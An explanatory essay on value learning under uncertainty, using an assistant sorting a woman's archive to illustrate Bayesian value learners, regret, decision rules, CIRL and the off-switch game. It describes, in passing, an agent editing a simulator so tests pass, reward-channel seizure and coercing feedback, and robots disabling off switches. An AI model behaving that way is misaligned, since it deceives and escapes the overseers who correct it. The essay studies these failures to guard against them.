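# Value learning under uncertainty: acting on revisable hypotheses about human preferences, and what can be guaranteed

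## Serving someone whose preferences are not yet known

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person or group wants while already acting on their behalf. The evidence may be choices, instructions, corrections or complaints. The person or group is the *principal*, and the *agent* acting for them may be a human employee or a piece of software. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave an early definition of a software agent that does this. Such an agent can learn and maximise a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) that it does not know at the start, provided its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function.

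*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the agent to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. He acts on his best guess and keeps trying to find out more. However, some actions taken on a guess can't be undone.

Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, considers a version of the problem in which an agent has unlimited computing power and data, so it can finish learning a person's preferences before it acts. Shah lists the use of a utility function "before it has converged" among the practical problems that this assumption sets aside. An agent with limited computing power and data faces that problem from the start.

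### An archive and two guesses about its owner

A woman asks a software assistant to sort her digital archive, which holds forty years of letters, photographs, scans and drafts. Many of the files look like duplicates. For each folder, the assistant can keep everything or permanently delete the apparent duplicates, with no backup. It has two *preference hypotheses*, or candidate accounts of what she wants. She may value space, because the disk is nearly full and she can't find anything in the clutter. Or she may value completeness, because two scans that look alike to a program differ in a way that matters to her, since only one shows the note her father pencilled in the margin.

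The assistant can still purge tomorrow a folder that it keeps today, but it cannot recover one it has purged. Keeping everything until it is sure would avoid irreversible mistakes, but it would also fill the disk and leave no room for new scans, which wouldn't help her if she wanted space. Asking her would resolve some of the uncertainty, but it would take up the evenings she had hoped the assistant would save.

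If waiting did no harm, decision theory would fairly clearly favour learning more before acting. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that evidence gathered without any loss cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, provided certain conditions hold, including that the agent's own acts do not change the probabilities of the facts in question. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a companion result for someone unsure of her own values. Under fairly broad conditions, pausing to distinguish her options more finely has positive expected value, so they advise refining first and maximising afterwards. They compute the gain as the value she expects her best option to have after reflection minus the value of her best option now, with no term for the delay. The delay is the hard part for the assistant, and neither result determines how long it should let the disk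 fill.

### Why not write the goal down?

The owner could instead give the assistant a fixed goal. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. He considers it unworkable outside artificial settings such as chess, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes an earlier remark by Russell that when a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective mentions only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, an assistant told to minimise storage while keeping one copy of every picture may compress the photographs until the faces blur, because the goal doesn't mention sharpness. The owner can add a rule about sharpness, but Soares objects that the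 system is still searching for the highest score, so it moves on to the nearest alternative that nobody has yet forbidden.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same worry. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward function covers only J of them (J < L), and resources are limited. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising the incomplete reward function drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low.

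Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. The grid operator rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

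That theorem deserves some caution because it assumes that the worth of each outcome is independent of the worth of every other, so that learning how she feels about losing one letter reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and his co-authors acknowledge that this assumption is limiting and relax it only in a stylised case, where outcomes fall into known groups of equal worth. Human preferences are surely more closely related than that, and the paper's illustration, in which a safe goal takes millions or billions of terabytes to specify, is hard to accept as an estimate. The archive is also riskier than the paper's setting. Random behaviour is harmless under the paper's conditions because real damage takes skill, but one careless click can do real damage in the archive.

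The two papers suggest similar remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the principal can do better if she is allowed to update the goal over time. Marklund and his co-authors suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, which also limits what it can deliver. They suggest learning human preferences while the agent operates as another possible remedy.

Dewey had already proposed replacing the agent's single utility function with a pool of candidates, each assigned a probability. Russell states the idea as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell points out that uncertainty alone changes very little. An agent that will never learn anything more can average its hypotheses into a single definite goal and pursue it like any other.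 Averaging goes wrong only when more evidence may still arrive. For example, if the archive's owner will never be heard from again, the assistant may as well act on the average of its two guesses, but if she is back on Thursday, keeping the folder until then has a value that the average leaves out. Assistance games, in which human and machine share a reward function that only the human knows, rely on such evidence continuing to arrive.

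The agent also has to treat feedback as evidence about the owner's preferences, not as a reward to collect. Suppose the owner writes "thank you" under some of the assistant's work. A reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to collect as much reward as it can, might seek more thanks by any means that worked. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a value learner treats the thanks as a clue to something else that it cares about. It gains nothing by tricking her into thanking it, because a thank-you obtained by trickery is a poorer clue.

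### The vocabulary

A *utility* function assigns one number to a whole course of events, measuring how good it is for the principal. A *reward* function assigns a number to each step, and the rewards add up to the utility, often with less weight on later steps. Tidying one folder, for example, earns a reward that counts towards the utility of the whole job of organizing the archive. Shah remarks that the choice between the two makes no material difference, as long as both may depend on the history. In the archive, deleting the second copy of a letter may be harmless but deleting the last copy is not, so the reward for a deletion has to depend on what the assistant deleted before.

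A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take after each possible history. "Keep everything until she has twice deleted a duplicate herself, then purge" is a policy. Two policies can choose the same actions for a thousand folders and different actions for the next one, so a clean record is only limited evidence of how a policy will act in the future.

The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent gives its hypotheses before it sees evidence, and the *posterior* is the set it gives them afterwards. The agent usually calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. When the owner buys a second disk rather than delete anything, the completeness hypothesis becomes more probable and the space hypothesis less probable.

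Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses on the list. *Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is on that list. Suppose she cares about privacy and wants every copy of certain letters gone. Keeping everything fails her, and so does purging duplicates, because it leaves one copy. No amount of evidence will lead the assistant to a hypothesis it never had, and it may well become very confident in whichever wrong hypothesis predicts her behaviour less badly.

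A *comparison class* is the set of strategies we judge an agent against. If the class holds only "always keep" and "always purge", an assistant can match the better of the two and still serve her poorly, since she wanted a different decision for the photographs than for the tax receipts. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the agent with an optimal policy for the same environment, while *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a mentor, a trusted supervisor whom the agent can ask and who need not be optimal. We can also judge an agent across a class of partners. A universal strategy succeeds with every partner in the class with whom some strategy succeeds.

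*Regret* is the agent's total shortfall against the best strategy in the comparison class. After T steps,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = V_{\text{best}}(T) - V_{\text{agent}}(T),$$

where each V is the total value collected so far, or its expectation when chance plays a part. If the best rule would have served the owner perfectly and the assistant wrongly kept twelve folders of junk, its regret is the cost of that junk. A "no-regret" guarantee does not promise zero regret. It promises that regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per step shrinks towards nothing. Regret equal to the square root of T, for example, comes to 10 units after 100 folders and 100 units after 10,000. The average has dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 per folder, and the total is ten times larger.

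A *mistake bound* is stricter in one way, because it sets a fixed limit on how many errors the learner can ever make, however the data arrive. With a bound of five, the assistant misjudges at most five folders, whether the archive holds a hundred or a million. The bound does not limit when the errors happen or how bad each one is.

A *trap* is a state from which lost value can never be recovered. For example, an archive is in a trap once it has lost the only legible scan of a letter. Kosoy's definition is stricter and requires that regret grow in proportion to time once the agent has entered the state. In Kosoy's example, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while taking action b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the roles of a and b. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking all future reward,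 and every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two. Under Kosoy's definition, losing the letter is a trap only if its owner goes on missing it every day. A single loss, however painful, barely changes the long-run average, so it is easy to overlook.

### Three questions that need separate answers

There are three separate questions to ask about the agent: whether it does well on average, whether it ever does something irreparable, and whether it learns the right thing at all. A guarantee on one is not a guarantee on the others, and a theorem about value learning may well settle only one.

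An assistant that handles ten thousand folders perfectly, except for one in which it permanently deletes letters from its user's father, still has an excellent average. Some definitions of regret don't count the loss at all. Plaut and colleagues explain that these definitions compare the agent with the reference policy only from the states the agent has actually reached. An agent in a permanently bad state, which they call Hell, then counts as a success, because no action available there is better than any other.

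Averages also hide how small risks accumulate. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. If an assistant has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting nothing precious in each folder, its average is 0.999, but its chance of getting through a thousand folders without such a loss is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

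A policy can be safe without being useful. "Always keep" never destroys a letter, but if the owner wanted to save space, the policy is wrong about every folder that contains a duplicate, and its regret grows as long as she keeps scanning.

Observers have more trouble telling whether the agent has learned the right thing, because a false belief can still produce good behaviour. Soares retells an old machine learning parable about a program meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did extremely well on the pictures held back for testing but poorly on new ones, because the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, and the program had learned to recognise brightness. The parable isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the same mistake could also happen in the archive. If every duplicate the owner has deleted was also a large file, "she dislikes duplicates"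 and "she dislikes large files" fit her behaviour equally well. The assistant can act on either hypothesis without error until it opens the folder of home videos, which are large but not duplicates.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot that learns from a person's choices between pairs of acts, and points out that it can never fully recover her utility function, because preferences alone do not determine it. This is often harmless, since any function that ranks the acts in the same order recommends the same one, but it matters when the agent must act without being sure of the outcome. Two owners would both answer "keep" when the assistant asks about a letter, even if one would mildly regret losing it and the other would never get over it. Only the first would want the assistant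 to purge a folder that is probably, but not certainly, junk.

Successful learning does not protect her either. An assistant that purges the letters and then reads her reply will be almost certain from then on that she values completeness, but the letters will already be gone.

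## Acting on a probability distribution over what the principal wants

The assistant has to decide what to do with a folder before the owner replies, while it is still unsure what she wants. *Learning What to Value* offers a way to do this. A rule assigns each utility function in Dewey's pool of candidates a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent then takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each candidate by its probability.

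To score an action, the agent runs through every complete history *h* that could follow, up to the last step of its working life. It weights each history by how likely the action makes it. Within each history it averages the candidates' scores, giving each candidate *U* the probability it would deserve in the light of that whole history. If $h_{<k}$ is the record before step *k*, the agent chooses

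$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

and the later actions inside *h* come from the same rule. A reinforcement learner uses the same outer sum but replaces the inner one with a total of rewards:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,(r_k+r_{k+1}+\dots+r_m).$$

Each *r* is a number that reaches the agent through some channel, and *m* is the last step. A future in which the agent takes control of the channel and gives itself high rewards scores very well, whereas in Dewey's formula a reward can only shift the probabilities of the candidates. LessWrong's *Value Learning* compares the design to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. No real machine could compute either sum in full, so a practical assistant can only approximate them.

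Dewey's formula becomes the reinforcement learner's if the pool holds only one candidate, the function that adds up the rewards. The pool and the rule P(*U* | *h*) make the agent a value learner, and its designers have to write both before the agent interacts with anyone.

### The archive in numbers

Suppose the assistant gives the space hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and the completeness hypothesis 0.3, and the two hypotheses score one folder like this:

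| | She wants space (0.7) | She wants completeness (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Keep | 2 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

The assistant keeps the folder, even though it thinks she would probably prefer to have the duplicates deleted. Purging is the better choice only if the probability that she wants space exceeds 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

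Knowing the truth first would be worth 9.4, so an answer from her is worth up to 9.4 − 3.8 = 5.6, the *value of information*. The assistant should ask if a question would take 2 points' worth of her evening, but if it would take 6, the assistant should keep the folder without asking. An ambiguous answer would be worth less than 5.6.

Asking earns those extra points under Dewey's formula only because P(*U* | *h*) is conditioned on the imagined future, including her answer. Suppose a programmer had frozen the weights at 0.7 and 0.3. The assistant expects her to say "space" with probability 0.7, after which it would purge the folder, and that purge is still worth only 1 under the frozen weights. With probability 0.3 she says "completeness" and it keeps the folder, which is worth 3.8. Asking and obeying is then worth 1.84, less than keeping the folder without asking, so this assistant would never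 ask. *Value learners and wireheading* makes the same point with a sandwich-delivery drone, which behaves sensibly only if it judges each action by the utility function it will have after the action.

### How much one deleted duplicate proves

Before the assistant has asked anything, the owner drags a duplicate into the bin herself. Suppose an owner who wants space would do this with probability 0.8, and one who wants completeness with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

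$$P(\text{space}\mid\text{she bins it})=\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}=\frac{0.56}{0.62}\approx0.90.$$

Purging is now worth 7.1 and keeping 2.6, so the assistant purges, despite about a 10 per cent chance of an irreparable loss. An answer would still be worth up to 2.7, so the assistant should ask first if she is in the next room.

The calculation changes if there are a hundred folders like this one. They all belong to the same woman, so the risks don't even out across folders. If the assistant purges them all, it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 2,000. One answer from her would settle all hundred folders, so it is worth up to 271 points, while bothering her loses only 3. An assistant that considers one folder at a time values the answer at no more than 2.71 points, so it never asks and runs a 10 per cent risk of wrecking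 the archive.

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 were arbitrary. Perhaps people who treasure their archives also discard the occasional blurred copy, and the second figure should be 0.6. The posterior for space is then 0.76, just below the threshold, so the assistant keeps the folder. Her behaviour and the utilities are the same in both versions, but the letters survive only in the second because the designer chose a different likelihood.

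In the comments on *Superintelligence 21*, one reader doubted that anybody could fully specify how to evaluate evidence, and saw no reason to expect the pool of candidate functions to contain an adequate one. Another argued that the distinction between value learning and reward seeking breaks down. If the owner trains the agent by shouting "Friendly!", the shout is what makes an example positive, so torturing her until she shouts is a valid generalisation. The reply was that a shout makes something a training example but doesn't make it an instance of what the agent is looking for. That is correct if the agent's evidence rule already separates the two. But the agent can't learn that separation from the data, and if its rule gives a forced shout the same weight as a voluntary one, the objection holds.

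*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the separation by giving the agent one distribution over the states and rewards that follow from its actions and another over which utility function is the true one. The paper also distinguishes the reward the agent observes from an "inner" reward that it never sees. For a chess agent, the inner reward is the referee's output, and the observed reward is the signal the agent receives, which may be corrupt. The agent has to learn the value of a board position from the observed reward, so its designers need an argument for when the observed reward can stand in for the referee's output.

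### Other rules for the same folder

Dewey's rule is one of several ways to use these numbers. The table shows the choice, expected utility and chance of irreparable loss under five rules, before and after the owner bins the duplicate.

| Rule | Before (space 0.70) | After (space 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | keep; 3.8; 0% | purge; 7.1; 10% |
| Act on the likeliest hypothesis | purge; 1.0; 30% | purge; 7.1; 10% |
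| Sample a hypothesis and act on it | purge 70% of the time; 1.8; 21% | purge 90% of the time; 6.7; 9% |
| Best worst case | keep; 3.8; 0% | keep; 2.6; 0% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | keep; 3.8; 0% | keep; 2.6; 0% |

Dewey's rule maximises expected utility, so it necessarily scores highest on that measure, and the table is not an argument for it. The table is more useful for showing what the other rules leave out.

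An assistant that acts on the most likely hypothesis ignores the −20. One commenter on *Superintelligence 21* defends this approach and thinks that children infer other people's goals this way. The commenter argues that an agent that averages over goals does a little for each of them and never commits to any, so its behaviour is seldom useful. That is a fair objection to packing a suitcase half for the beach and half for the mountains, but it doesn't justify deleting letters on a hypothesis that is only 70 per cent likely to be right.

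Sampling means drawing a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acting as if it were true. This can work well when the agent repeats a low-stakes choice many times, because every live hypothesis gets tried occasionally. In the archive, it amounts to flipping a weighted coin. The 1.84 matches the figure that the frozen weights gave for asking and obeying, because both calculations treat the signal as unrelated to what she wants.

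The worst-case rule is usually called maximin. University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* attributes it to Wald and lists it among the criteria for strict uncertainty, where no probabilities can be assigned. Under this rule the assistant keeps the folder because the worst outcome of keeping is 2 and the worst outcome of purging is −20. It would do the same if space were 99.9 per cent probable. In a softer version, the assistant considers a range of probabilities and maximises the lowest expected utility in that range. If the chance of space lies anywhere between 0.5 and 0.95, the lowest expected utility is −5 for purging (at 0.5) and 2.3 for keeping (at 0.95), so the assistant keeps the folder. If the range narrows to 0.85–0.95, the figures are 5.5 for purging and 2.3 for keeping, so it purges.

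*Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule* argues against this softer version through a character named Paranoid Perry, who assumes that every ambiguity will resolve against him. In the archive example, Perry assumes that the principal may well want completeness when he considers purging, and that she almost certainly wants space when he considers keeping. This is odd because her preferences don't depend on which option he is considering.

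To minimise worst-case regret, the assistant compares each action with the best action under the same hypothesis and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Purging falls short by 28 if she wants completeness, and keeping falls short by 8 if she wants space, so the assistant keeps. Maximin gives the same answer here, but the two rules can differ. If a full disk made keeping worth −19 to an owner who wants space, a maximin assistant would still keep, because the worst outcome of purging is −20. A regret minimiser would purge, because purging falls short by at most 28 and keeping by as much as 29. The regret rule also has a strange consequence if the assistant may randomise. Purging with probability 2/9 cuts the worst expected regret in the original example from 8 to 6.2, so an assistant that followed the rule strictly would decide at random whether to purge her father's correspondence.

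### Putting two hypotheses on one scale

The archive calculation assumes that a point under the space hypothesis is as large as a point under completeness. Suppose the designers had written the completeness scores as −2 and 0.8 instead of −20 and 8. An owner with those scores ranks every option and every gamble as before. But purging is now worth 6.4 and keeping 1.6. The assistant therefore purges straight away, with no new evidence about her.

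Adding 100 points to both completeness scores doesn't change the choice here, because it raises the expected scores of purging and keeping by 30 each. It would matter if the agent could steer its own evidence towards completeness, which *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) would describe as selecting the values it comes to possess.

Boutilier (2003) studied this problem as "expected expected utility" and warned that decisions made this way depend on how one writes down each utility function. Most authors fix a scale by convention. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* keeps all utilities between 0 and 1 "for convenience". If the archive assistant stretched each hypothesis to fill that range, the better option would score 1 and the worse one 0 under each hypothesis, and purging would have the higher expected utility, 0.7 to 0.3. The −20 would no longer affect the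 choice, and the assistant would again be acting on the most likely hypothesis.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes preferences by a vector of weights and uses two conventions, one in which the weights add up to 1 and one in which the vector has length 1. The paper treats them as equivalent, which is right for a single set of preferences because both give the same ranking. They are not equivalent when an agent averages over several sets. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner cares only about space, with weights (1, 0), or cares equally about space and completeness. The second set of weights is (0.5, 0.5) under the first convention and roughly (0.71, 0.71) under the second, so the averages are (0.75, 0.25) and roughly (0.85, 0.35). An option that gives up 1 unit of space for 2.5 units of completeness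 loses 0.125 on the first average and gains about 0.03 on the second.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) address a harder version of the problem, in which the agent is uncertain between rival moral theories. They point out that if one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight because its numbers are larger, and nobody knows how to put utilitarianism and a rule against lying on a common scale. They suggest that a theory's influence should depend only on the agent's credence (degree of belief) in it.

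Their first method gives every theory the same voting budget to use over a series of decisions. They found that theories vote tactically. A theory may use as much of its budget when little is at stake for it as when a lot is, and an option that is no theory's favourite can't win. Suppose the assistant could move the duplicates to a slow external drive, worth 9 if she wants space and 7 if she wants completeness. That option's expected utility is 8.4, far above that of purging or keeping them, but it would lose the vote.

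The second method, variance voting, removes the tactics by computing the votes from the theories' own values. For each theory *i* with credence $C_i$, the agent takes the long-run value $Q_i(a)$ of each action, subtracts the theory's average $\mu_i$ over the available actions, and divides by a typical spread $\sigma_i$. It then chooses

$$\arg\max_a\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

With a single folder and two options, this is again a majority vote, and the assistant purges. But Ecoffet and Lehman calculate the spread over all the situations the agent meets, so the result again depends partly on how much is at stake in each one. Suppose the archive has nine folders of receipts and one folder of letters. Under the completeness hypothesis, keeping and purging differ by only 2 points for each folder of receipts, but by 28 for the letters. Under the space hypothesis, they differ by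 8 points for every folder. The assistant now purges the receipts and keeps the letters, because the completeness hypothesis's preference is weak for the receipts and strong for the letters, relative to its spread over all ten folders.

Under variance voting, however, an option nobody would choose can change the result. If the single folder had a third button that made extra copies of every file, worth −50 if she wants space and 8 if she wants completeness, the assistant would switch from purging to keeping. The −50 widens the spread of scores under the space hypothesis, which makes its preference for purging over keeping relatively smaller. Ecoffet and Lehman found budget voting more resistant to this problem in their experiments. No deterministic voting method avoids every such flaw. Arrow's theorem, which they cite, shows that a method that ignores irrelevant options and respects unanimous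 preferences must let a single voter decide.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities* looks at what the functions should score. Functions that score every possible world contain a lot of detail that doesn't affect the agent's choice. An agent with two actions needs only two numbers from each function, the expected value of each action. Scaling by those numbers at least stops worlds the assistant could never bring about from affecting what happens to the letters.

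Two hypotheses about one woman should be easier to compare than two moral theories, because some of her concerns don't depend on which hypothesis is true. She values a free evening either way, so if both hypotheses assign it 2 points, their scores for the folders have a common unit. This assumes that the evening matters equally to her in both cases, which is another guess and may be wrong. The shared unit is still a better basis for an irreversible deletion than a programmer's habit of scaling all scores from 0 to 1.

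### An agent that can never find out

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a measure of loss that doesn't depend on scale. Ordinary regret does depend on it, since a policy with a regret of 1 under some reward function has a regret of 10 if someone multiplies the rewards by ten. Turner's *proportional regret* divides the shortfall by the whole gap between the best and worst that any policy could achieve:

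$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid R)=\frac{V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*}-V_R^{\min}}.$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}$ is the value of policy π under reward function *R*, and $V_R^{*}$ and $V_R^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values available. The best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

Turner then proves that an agent with no way of learning the true reward function can't guarantee a proportional regret below one half, so every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the agent's choices make some difference and that the set of possible reward functions contains some *R* together with a reversed copy, −*mR* + *b*, where *m* is positive. Reversing the rewards turns the best policy into the worst, so a policy that loses a share *x* of the attainable value under *R* loses 1 − *x* under the reversed copy, and one of these shares must be at least one half.

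Any two hypotheses that disagree about which of two options is better satisfy the second assumption, even though it sounds extreme because people rarely want the exact opposite of what someone else wants. In the archive example, multiplying the space scores of 10 and 2 by −3.5 and adding 15 gives the completeness scores of −20 and 8. Purging and keeping therefore each have a worst-case proportional regret of 1, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives the minimum, one half.

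The assumption is much stronger for a whole archive, because the assistant would have to treat it as possible that the owner wants the reverse in every folder at once. Turner shows that the assumption holds if the set is uninformative enough, for example if each state of the world could have any reward between two limits, independently of the others. An assistant that knows anything about people can rule out most of that set. The theorem also ignores probabilities, so a preference with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a near certainty. And because the measure ignores scale, losing 8 points by wrongly keeping counts the same as losing 28 by wrongly purging.

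The result is therefore a reason to make sure that the agent can learn, as Turner also concludes. Turner also analyses an agent whose principal reveals the true reward function at a random later time. The value of the agent's behaviour until then has two parts: the average reward it collects while waiting, and its ability to pursue the true reward function once it is revealed. Keeping options open matters more when the expected wait is short, but if the wait grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward.

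A supervisor who later switches the agent to the best policy can limit the damage if the agent can always return to its starting point. If the switch comes after *t* steps and the return takes *k* more, proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor per step. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of error and five to undo them, the bound is 14 per cent. This bound no longer holds if the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start, and Turner gives an example in which even a perfect correction one step later can't improve the worst case. The archive assistant can postpone such a choice for as long as the disk has room.

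## When to ask, wait or accept correction

Postponing a deletion helps the owner only if the assistant learns something while it waits. It can ask her a question, tell her what it plans and wait for an objection, or let her interrupt its work. These are all moves the assistant can make in an *assistance game*, where both players share a reward that only the human knows.

### Two players and one reward

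*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as an improvement on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour by assuming that she acts almost optimally. The paper identified two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goals. A robot that adopted the preferences of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. And a person who makes her coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never stops to show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

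Their game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players act, see each other's action and earn the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\Big],$$

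where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot. Nobody has to program the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both gain when the robot understands her. An earlier model by Fern and others also had a machine help a person with a hidden goal, but it treated her as part of the environment, so it couldn't represent her reasons for teaching.

In one of their examples, a person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considered every θ equally likely, and assumed she was ignoring it, would conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1. It would then make 90 paperclips,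 worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. An expert's ordinary behaviour is therefore not always the best demonstration.

The archive's owner could teach in the same way, by deleting one blurred duplicate while the assistant watches and leaving the annotated scans next to it. The assistant would then need different likelihoods in Bayes' rule, because a deletion meant as a lesson is stronger evidence of her preferences than one made to free space.

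Games in which two players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors show that this reduces the game to a planning problem for one decision-maker who can't see the whole state. An optimal robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ. With two hypotheses about the archive's owner, that posterior is a single number. The decision-maker must still plan an action for the human under every possible θ, so the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the size of Θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removes that exponential factor while still finding the optimal solution. This made it possible to solve larger games, in which the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions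 as teaching.

The alternative to an assistance game is to learn a reward function first and optimise it afterwards, as developers do when they train a model on human ratings. Shah and others argued in 2020 that assistance games are better. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises their reason, which is that a single policy handles both learning and acting, so useful behaviour such as teaching and asking questions can emerge. In the archive, a two-stage assistant would have to finish its questions before it touched a file. An assistant with one policy could sort the tax receipts today and leave an odd folder of letters until the owner is back on Thursday.

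### What her veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human, while switching off is worth 0. It can act immediately without consulting her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can approve the action or switch the robot off.

In the archive example, purging the folder is worth 10 if she wants space (probability 0.7) and −20 if she wants completeness, so purging at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 on average. If the assistant waits for her approval, she can veto the purge. A veto stops its work on the folder and is worth 0, rather than the 2 or 8 she would get if it had deliberately kept the folder. If she never makes a mistake, she approves the good purge and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3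 × 0 = 7.

In general the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],0\},$$

where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that she approves an action worth $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that Δ is never negative when she is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. This is another case of the rule that free information can't hurt. It works only because her decision depends on what she wants. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, whatever she preferred, waiting would be worth 0.5, less than purging at once.

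Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She then blocks some purges that she would have liked and approves some that she will regret, and waiting is worth

$$0.7\times10\,(1-e)-0.3\times20\,e=7-13e.$$

Waiting beats purging at once when *e* is below 6/13 (about 0.46). If the assistant can also keep the folder without asking, an option worth 3.8, waiting is best only when *e* is below about 0.25.

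Her mistakes matter more once the assistant is more confident. After she bins a duplicate and the probability of space rises to 0.90, the same error rate may lead the assistant to act without her.

| Probability that she wants space | Purge at once | Wait for a faultless veto | Gain from waiting | Waiting beats purging if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 46% |
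| 0.90 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, since people are less likely to make mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a model in which the archive's owner would approve with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means noisier choices. With β = 10, she wrongly blocks a good purge 27 per cent of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 4.4 at a probability of 0.70, so the assistant waits. At 0.90, waiting is worth 6.4 and purging 7.1, so the assistant purges.

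If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving an action rises with the action's worth, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is how much her corrections track her preferences, multiplied by how unsure the robot is. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random.

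We sometimes want this dependence on her judgment. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer her an off switch, because it knows where to go and she is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human signals her preference and the robot estimates her utilities from the signal. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she is less than fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for it to keep the switch.

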